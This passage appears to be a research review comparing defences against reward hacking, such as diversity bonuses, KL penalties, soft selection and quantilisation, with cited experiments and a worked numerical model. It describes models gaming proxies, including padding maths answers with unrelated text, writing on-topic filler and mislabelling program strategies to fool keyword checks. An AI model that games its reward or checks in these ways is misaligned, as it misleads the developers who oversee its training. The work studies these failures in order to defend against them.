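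If diversity reduced exploitation of the reward model, results from an independent judge should improve. But Li and colleagues had also dropped a step that rescales the rewards for each prompt and can magnify noise. Dropping that step alone gave 52.6% and 68.1%, so rewarding diversity added only 2.6 and 0.7 points. On difficult prompts, the model trained for diversity won 31.1%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary training, though the error ranges overlap.

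### A wider search finds more exploits

Looking for many kinds of solution makes it more likely that one of them is an exploit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, retells a well-known example involving a six-legged robot. The search looked for many kinds of gait, including gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. The researchers expected it to find none of that kind, but it found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

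Whether that gait is a hack depends on what the robot is for. It is a clever discovery if the robot only has to move, but useless if the robot carries a camera on its back. An ordinary search for the fastest gait might never have tried it, whereas a search across every pattern of foot contact includes patterns nobody thought possible.

The archive limited the consequences because the elbow gait took its own place and displaced no ordinary gait. Training a single policy offers less protection. Suppose a language model writes eight answers to a problem. Six are honest and share one strategy, one is a newly discovered hack that passes, and one fails. With α = 1 in *Rewarding the Rare*, the hack gets six times as much credit as each honest answer. A hack is usually rare when a model first finds it, so a bonus for rarity is largest at the stage when developers most want to avoid rewarding the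 hack.

The same rule works against the hack once it becomes common. If six answers use the hack and one is honest, the honest answer gets six times the credit of each hacking answer. Rewarding variety therefore tends to push accepted strategies towards equal shares. This helps when ordinary training would have converged on the hack, but hurts when the hack would have stayed rare.

The later check must also catch more exploits. A check that detects 95% of hacks misses a single hack 5% of the time, but given twenty different hacks, and assuming it detects each one independently, it misses at least one 64% of the time. A varied set is therefore harder to check than a uniform one, even though it also contains more good solutions.

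### When a model exploits the measure of variety

Rewarding variety requires measuring it, and a model can exploit that measure like any other proxy. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* gives a mild example. The researchers trained models to recommend a city to visit and asked each for 100 recommendations. After ordinary training, the model named Tokyo 97 times. A second model earned a bonus for the average distance between numerical representations of its answers' meanings. It named New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times.

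Two distant clusters of answers can score higher on average distance than an even spread. Four points spaced evenly along a line of length 1 are 0.56 apart on average, but with two points at each end the average is 0.67. The researchers preferred a measure based on a determinant, which reflects the volume the answers span, so near-duplicates add little. On this measure, four identical answers score 5, two unrelated pairs of duplicates score 9 and four unrelated answers score 16. When they used it, the model recommended eleven cities, although Budapest still accounted for 45 of the 100 answers.

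The better measure did not prevent the more serious exploit mentioned earlier, in which a model answered GSM8K problems correctly and then added unrelated text. In one example, it worked out that Gretchen had 110 coins and then began a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The reward depended only on the final answer to the original question, so the extra text did not lower it.

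The researchers tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the response and the question, so that irrelevant text would be rewarded less. The model switched to filler on the question's topic. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks took five hours a week, it invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog. The researchers give examples but don't report how often this happened.

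The exploit disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. On GSM8K, the chance of at least one correct answer among ten was 91.2%, compared with 87.9% for ordinary training, and single-answer accuracy was almost unchanged. But this fix replaces an exact check of the answer with a learned score that has its own flaws.

Li and colleagues saw similar padding when they measured diversity by the share of four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer. On competition mathematics, the model inserted text in other languages or remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-answer accuracy averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% from ordinary training and 26.9% when a classifier compared the meaning of answers instead. Here too, the only evidence of exploitation is examples, since the figures measure accuracy.

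### Rewarding variety only among correct answers

One fix is to give the diversity bonus only to correct answers, as GARDO does with good images. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. They rewarded mathematics answers for wording or equations that differed from the other answers to the same problem. When every answer could earn the bonus, or only wrong answers could, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept responses shorter, but accuracy stayed poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoided the collapse.

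This experiment measured the damage from an exploited diversity bonus, whereas most of the others only describe it. Hu and colleagues also capped the bonus and reduced its weight during training, because on a hard problem a model can produce a different answer more easily than a correct one. The bonus can change which policies are best, although they offer a proof that it does not. By their own calculation, the bonus for a finished answer is proportional to its measured diversity, so the more unusual of two correct answers receives more reward.

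Limiting the bonus for unusual answers to correct ones doesn't stop padding. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment, wrong answers earned nothing, however unusual they were, and the model still padded its answers. The bonus can also increase hacking if the test of correctness is flawed, because a hack that passes the test counts as correct and can earn the bonus.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, propose a version in which that effect is easy to calculate. They subtract γ · log p₀(x) from the reward of each correct answer, so that answers which were rare before training earn more. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy gives accepted answers probabilities proportional to

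p₀(x)^(1 − γ/β)

At γ = 0, this is the filter described earlier, which leaves the hack fraction unchanged. At γ = β, all accepted outputs become equally likely. Suppose the reference model assigns a total probability of 20% to honest answers and 5% to a single accepted hack.

| Honest answers in the reference | Hack fraction, γ = 0 | Hack fraction, γ = β/2 | Hack fraction, γ = β |
|---|---|---|---|
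| One output with 20% | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Four outputs with 5% each | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Twenty outputs with 1% each | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The bonus helps if the hack is more common than each honest answer and does harm if the hack is rarer. Gai and colleagues prove that their method compares well with a bonus applied to all answers, but the theorem assumes that the reward is correct for every answer. Their experiments measure accuracy and coverage, so they don't show what happens when the reward is wrong.

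They also found that an entropy bonus on all answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many correct solutions, but reduced performance on MATH500, whose problems have fewer. This limits the whole approach, because requiring several different solutions to a problem that has only one produces wrong answers.

### Multiplying, and checking that the strategy is real

If the reward multiplies quality by diversity instead of adding them, a worthless answer gets no reward for being unusual. Multiplying also removes the need to choose a weight for diversity. When Li and colleagues compared the two methods, multiplying had a win rate of 55.2% on one benchmark and adding had 53.2%. The methods did about equally well on creative writing and on the number of distinct answers.

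With a pass/fail reward, multiplying an answer's score by its diversity amounts to rewarding diversity only among accepted answers, so it leaves the same exploits open. With a graded reward, diversity can make up for mediocre quality. Multiplying also doesn't correct an inflated score. If a rare hack scores 10 with a diversity of 1, and a common honest answer scores 8 with a diversity of 0.5, the products are 10 and 4, so the hack's lead grows from 2 points to 6.

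Zhang and colleagues address a different exploit, falsely labelling a program's strategy. Their model labels each program as using a solver, an exact algorithm or a heuristic search, and correct programs with rarer labels get a larger diversity bonus. If seven of eight correct programs use a solver and one uses heuristic search, the main part of the bonus is 1 for the heuristic search program and 0.06 for each solver program. A model could get the larger bonus by writing a solver program and labelling it heuristic search.

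To prevent this, the training system checks for evidence of the declared strategy. A program labelled as using a solver must call one. A program labelled as heuristic search must not call a solver, and the response must contain a sign of a heuristic method, such as the term "simulated annealing". Mislabelled programs earn no diversity bonus, and the system excludes them when counting how common each strategy is.

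In the experiments, the full diversity reward raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 42.6% to 45.6%, and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts from 58.5% to 62.3%. These figures don't measure how many false labels the checks caught. A model can probably fool the checks, because for heuristic search and exact algorithms they accept keywords in the explanation as well as in the code. A response could pass by mentioning simulated annealing in its explanation while its program does something else, provided the program doesn't call a solver.

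The bonus also rewards programs with unusual running times, because an unusual time suggests that a program works differently. A model could in principle earn this part of the bonus by adding a pause, though Zhang and colleagues report that the bonus did not lead to slow programs.

Even a perfect check of strategy would show only that the solutions differ. A program that returns copied answers uses a different strategy from one that solves the task, so it would pass the check and receive the bonus.

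## Experiments that tried both on the same flawed reward

Most experiments on reward hacking test one defence at a time. Yu and colleagues, for example, tested a penalty on unfamiliar answers but no method for diversifying solutions. Comparing their gains with those of a diversity method on another task would confuse the effect of the defence with the effects of the model, the task and the flaw. A fair comparison applies both defences to the same flawed reward and measures true reward separately. Few studies do this, and the closest ones each omit part of the comparison.

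### A robot with a faulty simulator

The clearest case is the robot controller that Khattar and colleagues studied, which chooses among up to 75 candidate action sequences. A simulator predicts the next five steps of each sequence, and the score gives equal weight to predicted safety and progress. The robot carries out five steps of the chosen sequence, and then the controller chooses again. The 60 task cases include placing objects and handing them over, with safety rules on grasping and on contact with obstacles and people's hands.

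The researchers tested three errors in the simulator. One shifts the predicted positions of objects at random, typically by about 10 cm along each axis. The other two make the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The world the robot acts in stays accurate, so they could check how good each chosen action really was. Their main measure of success is *safe completion*, finishing the task without breaking a safety rule.

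In one task, the robot had to place a frying pan. With position errors, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the average predicted score of the chosen action from 0.119 to 0.196, but the accurate score of the same actions fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task, although it reached a 100% success rate when an accurate simulator did the scoring.

### Why a safety filter missed more as the pool grew

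The robot can choose an unsafe action even when the simulator predicts the violation, because predicted progress can outweigh the safety penalty. The filter described earlier prevents this by removing actions with predicted violations, then picking the remaining action with the most predicted progress.

With position errors, the filter's unsafe choices still rose from 95 decisions with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. A larger pool is more likely to contain an unsafe action that looks safe and outranks the rest. For example, if 2% of proposals were unsafe short cuts that made more progress than anything else, and the simulator failed to detect the danger in one in five of them, 0.4% of proposals would be unsafe, look safe and outrank all the others. The filter would pick one of these in 2% of decisions with 5 candidates and in 26% with 75. The actual increase was much smaller, perhaps because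 safe actions often made just as much progress.

Part of the increase may also come from which decisions the researchers counted. In 268 decisions, none of the first 5 candidates looked safe, so the filter chose nothing and the researchers left those decisions out. With 75 candidates, the filter always had something to choose, so the count included them. These decisions were probably dangerous, since nearly every proposal looked unsafe, and they could account for some of the 66 additional mistakes.

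The other two errors provide a check, because the number of decisions in those runs hardly changed with the size of the pool. As the pool grew, unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. The robot was using the ordinary combined score, but the filter would have made the same choices. An action predicted to be safe carries no safety penalty, so if it has the best combined score, it also has the most predicted progress among the actions that pass the filter.

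Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the simulator's own predictions can filter out these actions, which slightly overstates the case. A stricter filter that required a margin, such as a predicted clearance of 20 cm from any obstacle, would catch some of the actions that only just looked safe, though it would also reject more good actions. They did not test such a filter.

### Soft selection under the same errors

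Soft selection picks one candidate sequence at random for the robot to carry out. Each candidate's probability is proportional to exp(s · score/σ), where σ is the typical spread of scores within a pool and s sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. This spreads the choice over several candidates and limits how much a high score can raise a candidate's chances, so it fits both definitions used here.

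The researchers tried four values of s, from 0.5 to 16, with 75 candidates. The table compares always choosing the top-scoring candidate with the setting they highlighted for each error.

| Error in the simulator | Top score: safe completion, violations | Soft selection: safe completion, violations | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random position errors | 44.5%, 9.8% | 45.8%, 8.2% | 2 |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7%, 7.8% | 53.0%, 5.2% | 16 |
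| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8%, 9.5% | 52.2%, 7.2% | 8 |

With a single candidate and no scoring at all, the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and broke a rule in 10.3%.

Soft selection helped least with position errors, where the score contained little useful information. Randomising can reduce the damage from an inflated score but can't add information the score lacks. For position errors, the chosen action's predicted score averaged 0.190 and its accurate score only 0.020, so nearly nine tenths of the prediction was exaggeration, compared with less than a fifth for the other two errors.

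The two larger gains came from very little spreading. At s = 16, a candidate that leads another by one typical spread is about 9 million times more likely to be chosen, so the choice is random only among candidates with nearly equal scores. In effect, tiny differences in score no longer determined what the robot chose, much as with the grouped reward scores described earlier.

These gains are also uncertain. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so a 90% interval for safe completion extends more than 3 points either way, and the best of four settings will tend to look better than it is. Soft selection may also have helped for reasons other than hedging against the simulator's errors. Always taking the top score from the accurate simulator gave 49.8% safe completion, less than soft selection achieved with two of the faulty simulators, although it also gave the fewest violations, at 4.5%.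 If soft selection worked only by hedging, using it with a faulty simulator should not beat using the accurate one. Even an accurate score covers only the next five steps, so a little randomness may help in other ways, such as getting the robot out of a dead end. Running soft selection with the accurate simulator would separate these explanations.

Soft selection controlled the robot and was measured by the rate of completed tasks. The researchers tested the safety filter only on decisions saved from earlier runs, in 40 of the 60 cases, and counted unsafe choices. Because the filter never controlled the robot, nobody knows which situations it would have reached, how many tasks it would have finished or what would have happened when it found no safe action. These results therefore don't show that soft selection is better than the filter.

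Drawing fewer candidates is a restriction that did control the robot. These results compare always taking the top score with soft selection at s = 16, in the hardest group of tasks involving people, with an arm that responded too strongly.

| Method | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Top of 30 candidates | 82% | 10% |
| Top of 75 candidates | 70% | 18% |
| Soft selection from 75 candidates | 68% | 12% |

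Here the restriction did better than diversifying. But each row has only 50 episodes, and the researchers picked this group because it showed a strong effect. Khalaf and colleagues tested language models on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and neither approach had a clear advantage when reward hacking appeared. Tuned soft selection from a large pool reached the same peak true reward as best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

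### Changing the weights in the score

Khattar and colleagues also tried to repair the score, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) that fits the weights of several combined models to a few samples with known true reward. They fitted new safety and progress weights for each error and compared them with the original weights under soft selection at s = 16.

| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, before and after | Violations, before and after |
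|---|---|---|
| Random position errors | 45.5%, 47.7% | 8.5%, 9.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 54.2%, 48.8% | 3.2%, 5.1% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 52.3%, 53.9% | 5.4%, 4.4% |

When the predictions had position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, because predictions that are off by 10 cm are of little use for judging whether the arm will touch something. The robot then finished more tasks but broke more rules. Even this mixed result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers fitted and tested these weights on the same 60 cases.

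For the other two errors, they fitted the weights on three cases, which may be too few, and tested them on the remaining 57. The new weights also changed how sharply the robot favoured high scores. When the arm responded too weakly, the new weights cut the influence of predicted safety to about a third of its earlier level and that of predicted progress to about a quarter. The worse results for that error could come from the robot favouring high scores less sharply as much as from the new balance between the weights.

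In the group of tasks with people, recalibration raised safe completion from 68% to 86% and reduced violations from 12% to 4%. A developer who tested only that group would have adopted a change that makes the robot worse under a different error.

### An image generator with both defences

*GARDO* combines a restriction with a diversity term and tests what each contributes. The researchers trained an image generator on one of two proxy rewards, which score either whether the text in an image is legible and correct or whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Without a penalty, the generator learned to produce accurate text in noisy images with blurred backgrounds.

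The restriction is a KL penalty applied only to suspicious images. For each image, the method takes the share of the batch that the image beats on the text proxy and subtracts the average share it beats on two other scorers, which rate general appeal. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but an average of only 40% on the other scorers gets 0.55. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the largest differences. The method also resets the reference model to the current one at least every 100 training steps, much as Ackermann and colleagues did with a language model.

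The diversity term changes how strongly training reinforces each above-average image. The generator makes 24 images for a prompt, and an image's *advantage* is how far its score is above or below the group's average. If the advantage is positive, the method multiplies it by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured on features from a separate vision model. An advantage of 0.5 becomes 0.1 at a distance of 0.2, and 0.01 for a near-copy at a distance of 0.02. Below-average images keep their negative advantages.

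The table shows the results after 600 training steps on the text proxy and 2,000 on the object proxy. Quality is the score from HPSv3, a model of human preferences that was not used in training. Variety is the average distance between images generated from the same prompt, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Text: proxy, quality, variety | Objects: proxy, quality, variety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58, 9.70, 21.8 | 0.63, 9.70, 21.8 |
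| No penalty | 0.92, 8.32, 19.4 | 0.94, 6.91, 15.9 |
| KL penalty on every image | 0.86, 9.89, 21.3 | 0.81, 10.17, 21.7 |
| Selective penalty | 0.91, 9.22, 19.9 | 0.95, 8.61, 20.0 |
| Selective penalty and diversity term | 0.92, 9.75, 21.6 | 0.95, 9.27, 25.0 |

On the object proxy, training without a penalty lowered quality by 2.8 points. The selective penalty recovered 1.7 of those points, and adding the diversity term recovered another 0.7. The penalty also recovered more quality than the diversity term on the text proxy, while the diversity term added more variety than the penalty on both proxies.

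With the plain KL penalty, the generator scored best on both proxies for quality but learned the tasks less well. Which method is better depends on how much a user values the right number of objects over a pleasant image. A strong penalty did more harm in a counting test, where the generator trained on prompts with up to nine objects and then had to draw ten. It succeeded 9% of the time with a KL penalty of 0.04 on every image, 28% with no penalty and 38% with the full method. The penalty kept the generator close to the untrained model, which succeeded only 1% of the time.

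Some of the benefit attributed to the diversity term may not come from variety. The paper describes the term as amplifying the reward for varied images, but multiplying the reward by a distance below 1 shrinks it. With typical distances of about 0.2, the published formula makes training respond much less to good images than to bad ones, which could reduce overoptimisation even if variety had no effect. The only test of the diversity term alone was on a toy problem in which the reward was correct.

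HPSv3 is also a learned score, so it is only a rough measure of quality. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that image generators exploited a wide range of rewards, earning high scores for unrealistic images full of visual errors. The generator was not trained directly on HPSv3, but HPSv3 may share flaws with the two scorers used to choose which images to penalise.

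### An entropy bonus against a KL penalty

Çağatan and Akgün (2025) compared the two defences more directly in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries, using a learned reward model and either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Another language model judged their summaries against reference summaries.

The KL penalty kept training stable at all three model sizes. At the same learning rate, the models with an entropy bonus quickly began to exploit the reward, however large or small the bonus was. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth stabilised the smallest and largest of these models, but the smallest did about as well without any bonus. The middle-sized model did not improve on its starting point even at a twentieth of the original rate.

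A KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back towards the reference, whereas an entropy bonus rewards unlikely text of any kind. In these experiments the bonus tended to rise in the runs that went wrong and fall in the stable ones. Reversing its sign, so that it rewarded predictable text, stopped the smallest model from exploiting the reward at the higher learning rate. The same change did not stop the mid-sized model from doing so.

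This is fairly strong evidence against using an entropy bonus in place of a trusted reference, but the entropy bonus was weaker than the KL penalty. Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy bonus by the length of the summary, so that the model couldn't get a larger bonus by writing more, but they didn't divide the KL penalty. For a 50-token summary, their largest entropy weight of 0.5 was effectively 0.01, compared with 0.05 for the KL penalty. They also ran each setting only once. An entropy bonus rewards unlikely wording, so the result is little evidence about methods that reward different kinds of solution.

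*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) compares a KL penalty with a method that aims to preserve variety in an image generator. The method drops unpromising images partway through generation and branches the promising ones. The paper reports that it balanced reward and variety better than a KL penalty did, and that adding the penalty to the method made it worse. But the comparison measured reward with the same score used in training, which rates how well an image matches its prompt. The paper notes that this score can rate cooked chicken beside a chessboard highly for the prompt "chicken playing chess". A method could therefore win this comparison by producing a wider variety of hacks. Human raters preferred the method's images to those from two other training methods, but neither used a KL penalty.

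### The comparisons still missing

To separate the effects of the two defences, an experiment needs four versions of the same system: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone and one with both. All four studies include a version with neither, but they differ in which of the other three they include.

| Study | Restriction alone | Spreading alone | Both | Measure of true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
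| Khattar and colleagues | Fewer candidates; filter on saved decisions only | Soft selection | No | Outcome in an accurate simulator |
| *GARDO* | Yes | Toy problem only | Yes | Other learned scores |
| Çağatan and Akgün | Yes | Yes | No | A language model's judgement |
| Neupane and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | None for the KL penalty |

The gap in the second row matters because the diversity term in *GARDO* can also reward a new hack. The term may be safe to use only with the selective penalty. If so, it could improve quality when combined with the penalty but reduce it when used alone.

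The ranking also depends on what the researchers hold equal. With equal training time on the object proxy, the plain KL penalty reached a proxy score of 0.81 and produced the best images. The run without a penalty must have passed through 0.81 before reaching 0.94, and its images may have looked just as good at that point. Comparing the methods at equal proxy scores would avoid this problem. A further experiment in *GARDO*, with a different training algorithm, comes close to doing this.

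| Training on the object proxy | Steps | Proxy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 |
| KL penalty on every image | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 |
| KL penalty on every image | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 |
| Selective penalty and diversity term | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 |

Here the combined method beat the plain penalty on both measures, even when the plain penalty was trained for three times as long. This is the best evidence that combining the defences can work better than a uniform penalty. It doesn't show which part of the combined method caused the improvement, and that method also used two extra scorers.

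The robot experiment had the best measure of true reward but too few episodes to rank methods that perform similarly. It would need about 2,450 independent episodes per method, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference in safe completion at the 5% significance level. Comparing the methods on matched cases could reduce that number.

None of these experiments tests the strongest argument for diversity, which is that a designer can collect several different solutions and use a better check to choose among them. Researchers could test this with the robot set-up. They could use the faulty simulator to make two shortlists, one of the five highest-scoring sequences and one of five high-scoring sequences that move the arm in different ways, and then use the accurate simulator to choose one sequence from each.

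## A worked example: which defence fails under which conditions

These experiments changed several things at once, so we use a small invented model to change one condition at a time. Suppose an agent can produce 1,000 different outputs for a task.

| Outputs | Number | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good and honest | 95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hacks | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |

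The model illustrates when each defence fails but does not measure real systems. It covers a single choice from a fixed set, whereas training changes which outputs an agent produces later. Because it considers only one task, it also cannot show the effect of many prompts accepting the same wrong answer. In the multiplication experiment of Li and colleagues, the number of such prompts explained 43% of the variation in one measure of hacking, while the verifier's error rate explained 12%.

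### The starting case

An agent that maximises the score always picks a hack and earns a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random from the 100 outputs scoring at least 0.9 gets a hack 5% of the time, so its true reward averages 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

Raising the bar to 0.95 leaves only the hacks to choose from. The guarantee that Everitt and colleagues proved for random choice assumes that high rewards are plentiful. At a bar of 0.95, that would require at least 50 outputs scoring that highly, but here there are five.

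| Random choice from | Chance of a hack | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 100% | 0 |
| Top 10 | 50% | 0.45 |
| Top 50 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 100 | 5% | 0.855 |
| Top 200 | 2.5% | 0.68 |
| All 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.54 |

If the score is right and the five top outputs really are worth 1, choosing at random from the top 100 does worse than maximising, with an average value of 0.905 instead of 1. If the designers assign probability p to those five being genuine, the expected value is p for maximising and 0.855 + 0.05p for choosing at random, so maximising is better only if p exceeds 90%.

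That threshold depends on how much better the top outputs appear to be. If they scored 10 instead of 1, maximising would be better whenever p exceeded 9%. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related objection that agents that optimise less strongly would probably lose too much performance, because the limit applies to all of their planning. The objection is strong when the best outputs are far better than good ones and a hack only wastes an attempt.

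### How clean the trusted source is

Suppose we also have a trusted source, such as recorded human work, and 10% of its outputs score at least 0.9. A quantiliser with q = 10% draws from exactly those outputs.

If 0.1% of the source's outputs are hacks, the quantiliser averages 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.899, which is higher than the even draw's 0.855. If 30% are hacks, it averages 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which is lower. The two methods tie when 5% of the source's outputs are hacks, because the even draw also contains 5% hacks.

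A very small q makes even the clean source dangerous, as in the earlier examples. Hacks make up only 0.01% of its outputs, but 5% of what a quantiliser keeps at q = 0.2%.

Designers can roughly tell which case they are in by auditing some of the source's high-scoring outputs. If 5% of those outputs were hacks, an audit of 59 would have less than a 5% chance of finding none. So finding none is fairly good evidence that the source is better than the even draw.

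Published hack rates can't replace that audit, because hacks can be more common among a source's high-scoring outputs than among its outputs overall. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But if a source hacks in 1% of its outputs, and 10% of its outputs score well, including every hack, then 10% of its high-scoring outputs are hacks.

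*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations generally became more common with successive model releases, until GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. It warns that these rates depend partly on how many openings each task leaves, so an audit of the task at hand is more informative than the rates. Before training, Zhang estimated how leaky each problem's tests were. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrong code those tests later rewarded.

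### A hack that comes in many versions

If the five hacks are replaced with a single trick written in 900 superficially different ways, the accepted set contains 95 honest outputs and 900 hacks. An even draw then picks a hack 900/995 ≈ 90% of the time and averages 0.09.

Suppose the honest outputs use 19 methods, with five outputs for each. An agent that first picks a kind of solution at random, then an output of that kind, gets the hack 1/20 = 5% of the time and is back to 0.855. The clean source would do even better, because adding versions doesn't change how often people use the trick.

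Drawing by kind helps only when the hacks have more versions per kind than the honest outputs do. If all 95 honest outputs used one method and the original five hacks were five different tricks, drawing by kind would produce a hack 5/6 of the time (about 83%), compared with 5% when drawing by output.

It also needs accurate grouping. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked a program that groups short answers by meaning and reported about 6% errors, mostly because the program put answers with the same meaning in separate groups. Far fewer errors would do damage in the model. If the program put nine of the 900 hacks in separate groups of one, ten of the 29 groups would be hacks, and the hack fraction would rise from 5% to 34%.

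*Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets* (2025) shows that a simple version of reward-proportional sampling also miscounts symmetrical graphs, giving them too little probability. A plain ring of six identical atoms has 12 symmetries, so it would get a twelfth of its proper share. Multiplying each graph's reward by its number of symmetries corrects this.

Near-copies can even distort the score before the agent chooses anything, and drawing by kind can't repair that. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate, so the ranking depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 75%. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 57.5%. If a near-copy of C is added, A still wins 60%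 but B now wins 63% and ranks first. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that this keeps the learned rewards stable when near-copies are added.

### A hack that does serious damage

So far the example has given a hack a value of 0. If the value is −100 instead, the even draw from the original top 100 averages 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 100 ≈ −4.1, and the designers would do better to use no output at all. The draw is better than no output only if the hack fraction is below 0.9/100.9, or about 0.9%. An audit needs about 330 clean results to support that limit, instead of 59.

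The clean source meets the requirement. But as the cost rises, the designers should eventually stop favouring high scores even with that source, and copy it instead.

| Cost of a hack | Even draw from top 100 | Clean source, q = 10% | Copying the clean source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100 | −4.1 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | −49 | −0.10 | 0.44 |

Copying becomes better than quantilising when the harm from a hack reaches about 400. According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilising is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than the source's average. Here such actions make up a tenth of the source's outputs, and choosing them gains about 0.36 per attempt. That gain stays fixed as hacks become more harmful, while the extra expected harm from quantilising grows.

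*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured a similar effect on programming problems. A language model kept writing programs until one passed a set of tests. A correct program earned 1 point, and a wrong program that passed lost up to 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best limit on attempts was often five or fewer. For a weak model, the best limit could be zero if a wrong program lost more points than a correct one earned.

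More attempts hurt because easy problems tend to be finished early, so most later attempts go to hard problems, where a pass is more likely to be wrong. Suppose each attempt at an easy problem is right 60% of the time and wrong but still passes 2% of the time. About 3% of its passes are then wrong. If the figures for a hard problem are 1% and 4%, 80% of its passes are wrong.

### Using five outputs, or checking them first

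Suppose the agent makes five uniform random draws from the original top 100 and the designers use all five. The chance that at least one is a hack is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. That may be acceptable for five separate experiments, but not for five parts of one bridge. With the clean source, the chance is 0.5%.

The result is very different if the five go to a later check first. Say the check passes 90% of honest outputs and 10% of hacks, and the designers use one of the passing outputs, picked at random. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that the output they use is honest:

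(a/s) · [ 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ ]

Here a is the chance that a candidate is honest and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. The second factor is the probability that at least one of N candidates passes, and a/s is the share of passing candidates that are honest. In the model, a = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and s = 0.855 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

The last column shows what happens if the designers instead use the passing output with the highest proxy reward. They then use a hack whenever at least one passes, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995ᴺ.

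| Candidates | Honest, random pick | Hack, random pick | Hack, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| 75 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 31% |

Adding candidates barely changes the risk of a hack if the final choice is random, but using the flawed score to choose among the candidates that pass the check undoes much of the protection. The robot safety filter that Khattar and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

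The check also works well only if enough of the candidates are honest. When the agent draws by output from the set with 900 versions of the hack, only 49% of the candidates that pass are honest, even though the check is as accurate as before.

Repeating the same check may not help. Suppose each call passes an honest output 90% of the time and a hack 70% of the time. After one call, 3.9% of the accepted outputs are hacks, and with a majority vote of three calls, 4.1% are. As more calls are added, nearly everything passes and the share returns to the original 5%. Iyengar proves that repeated calls do this harm when they raise the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. Real language-model judges met that condition on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers passed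 at least six of eight judges.

Evaluators with separate weaknesses are more valuable. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most m evaluators can be corrupt, an agent can learn the true reward of a state by taking a majority vote among more than 2m of them. Eleven evaluators are therefore enough if no more than five can be corrupt. As with averaged reward models, the vote fails if all eleven share a flaw.

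### A good solution that the source never produces

Suppose the source produces only the 900 ordinary outputs, because nobody has thought of the better methods. A quantiliser then earns 0.5 whatever its q, while the even draw from the top 100 still earns 0.855. If a hack loses 100, though, the source's ordinary but safe outputs are preferable.

Better scoring doesn't remove this limit. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, notes that a filter cannot recover a successful action the robot's policy never proposes. *SAGE* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own training method, which can only redistribute probability among outputs the reference model could already produce.

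It is hard to tell whether a source never produces something or only rarely does. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a vision-language model on spatial problems of five or more steps, and it solved none in up to 512 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems of six and seven steps, longer than any in its training. This may not be a new ability, because an answer with a one-in-1,000 chance per attempt would be missing from 512 attempts 60% of the time.

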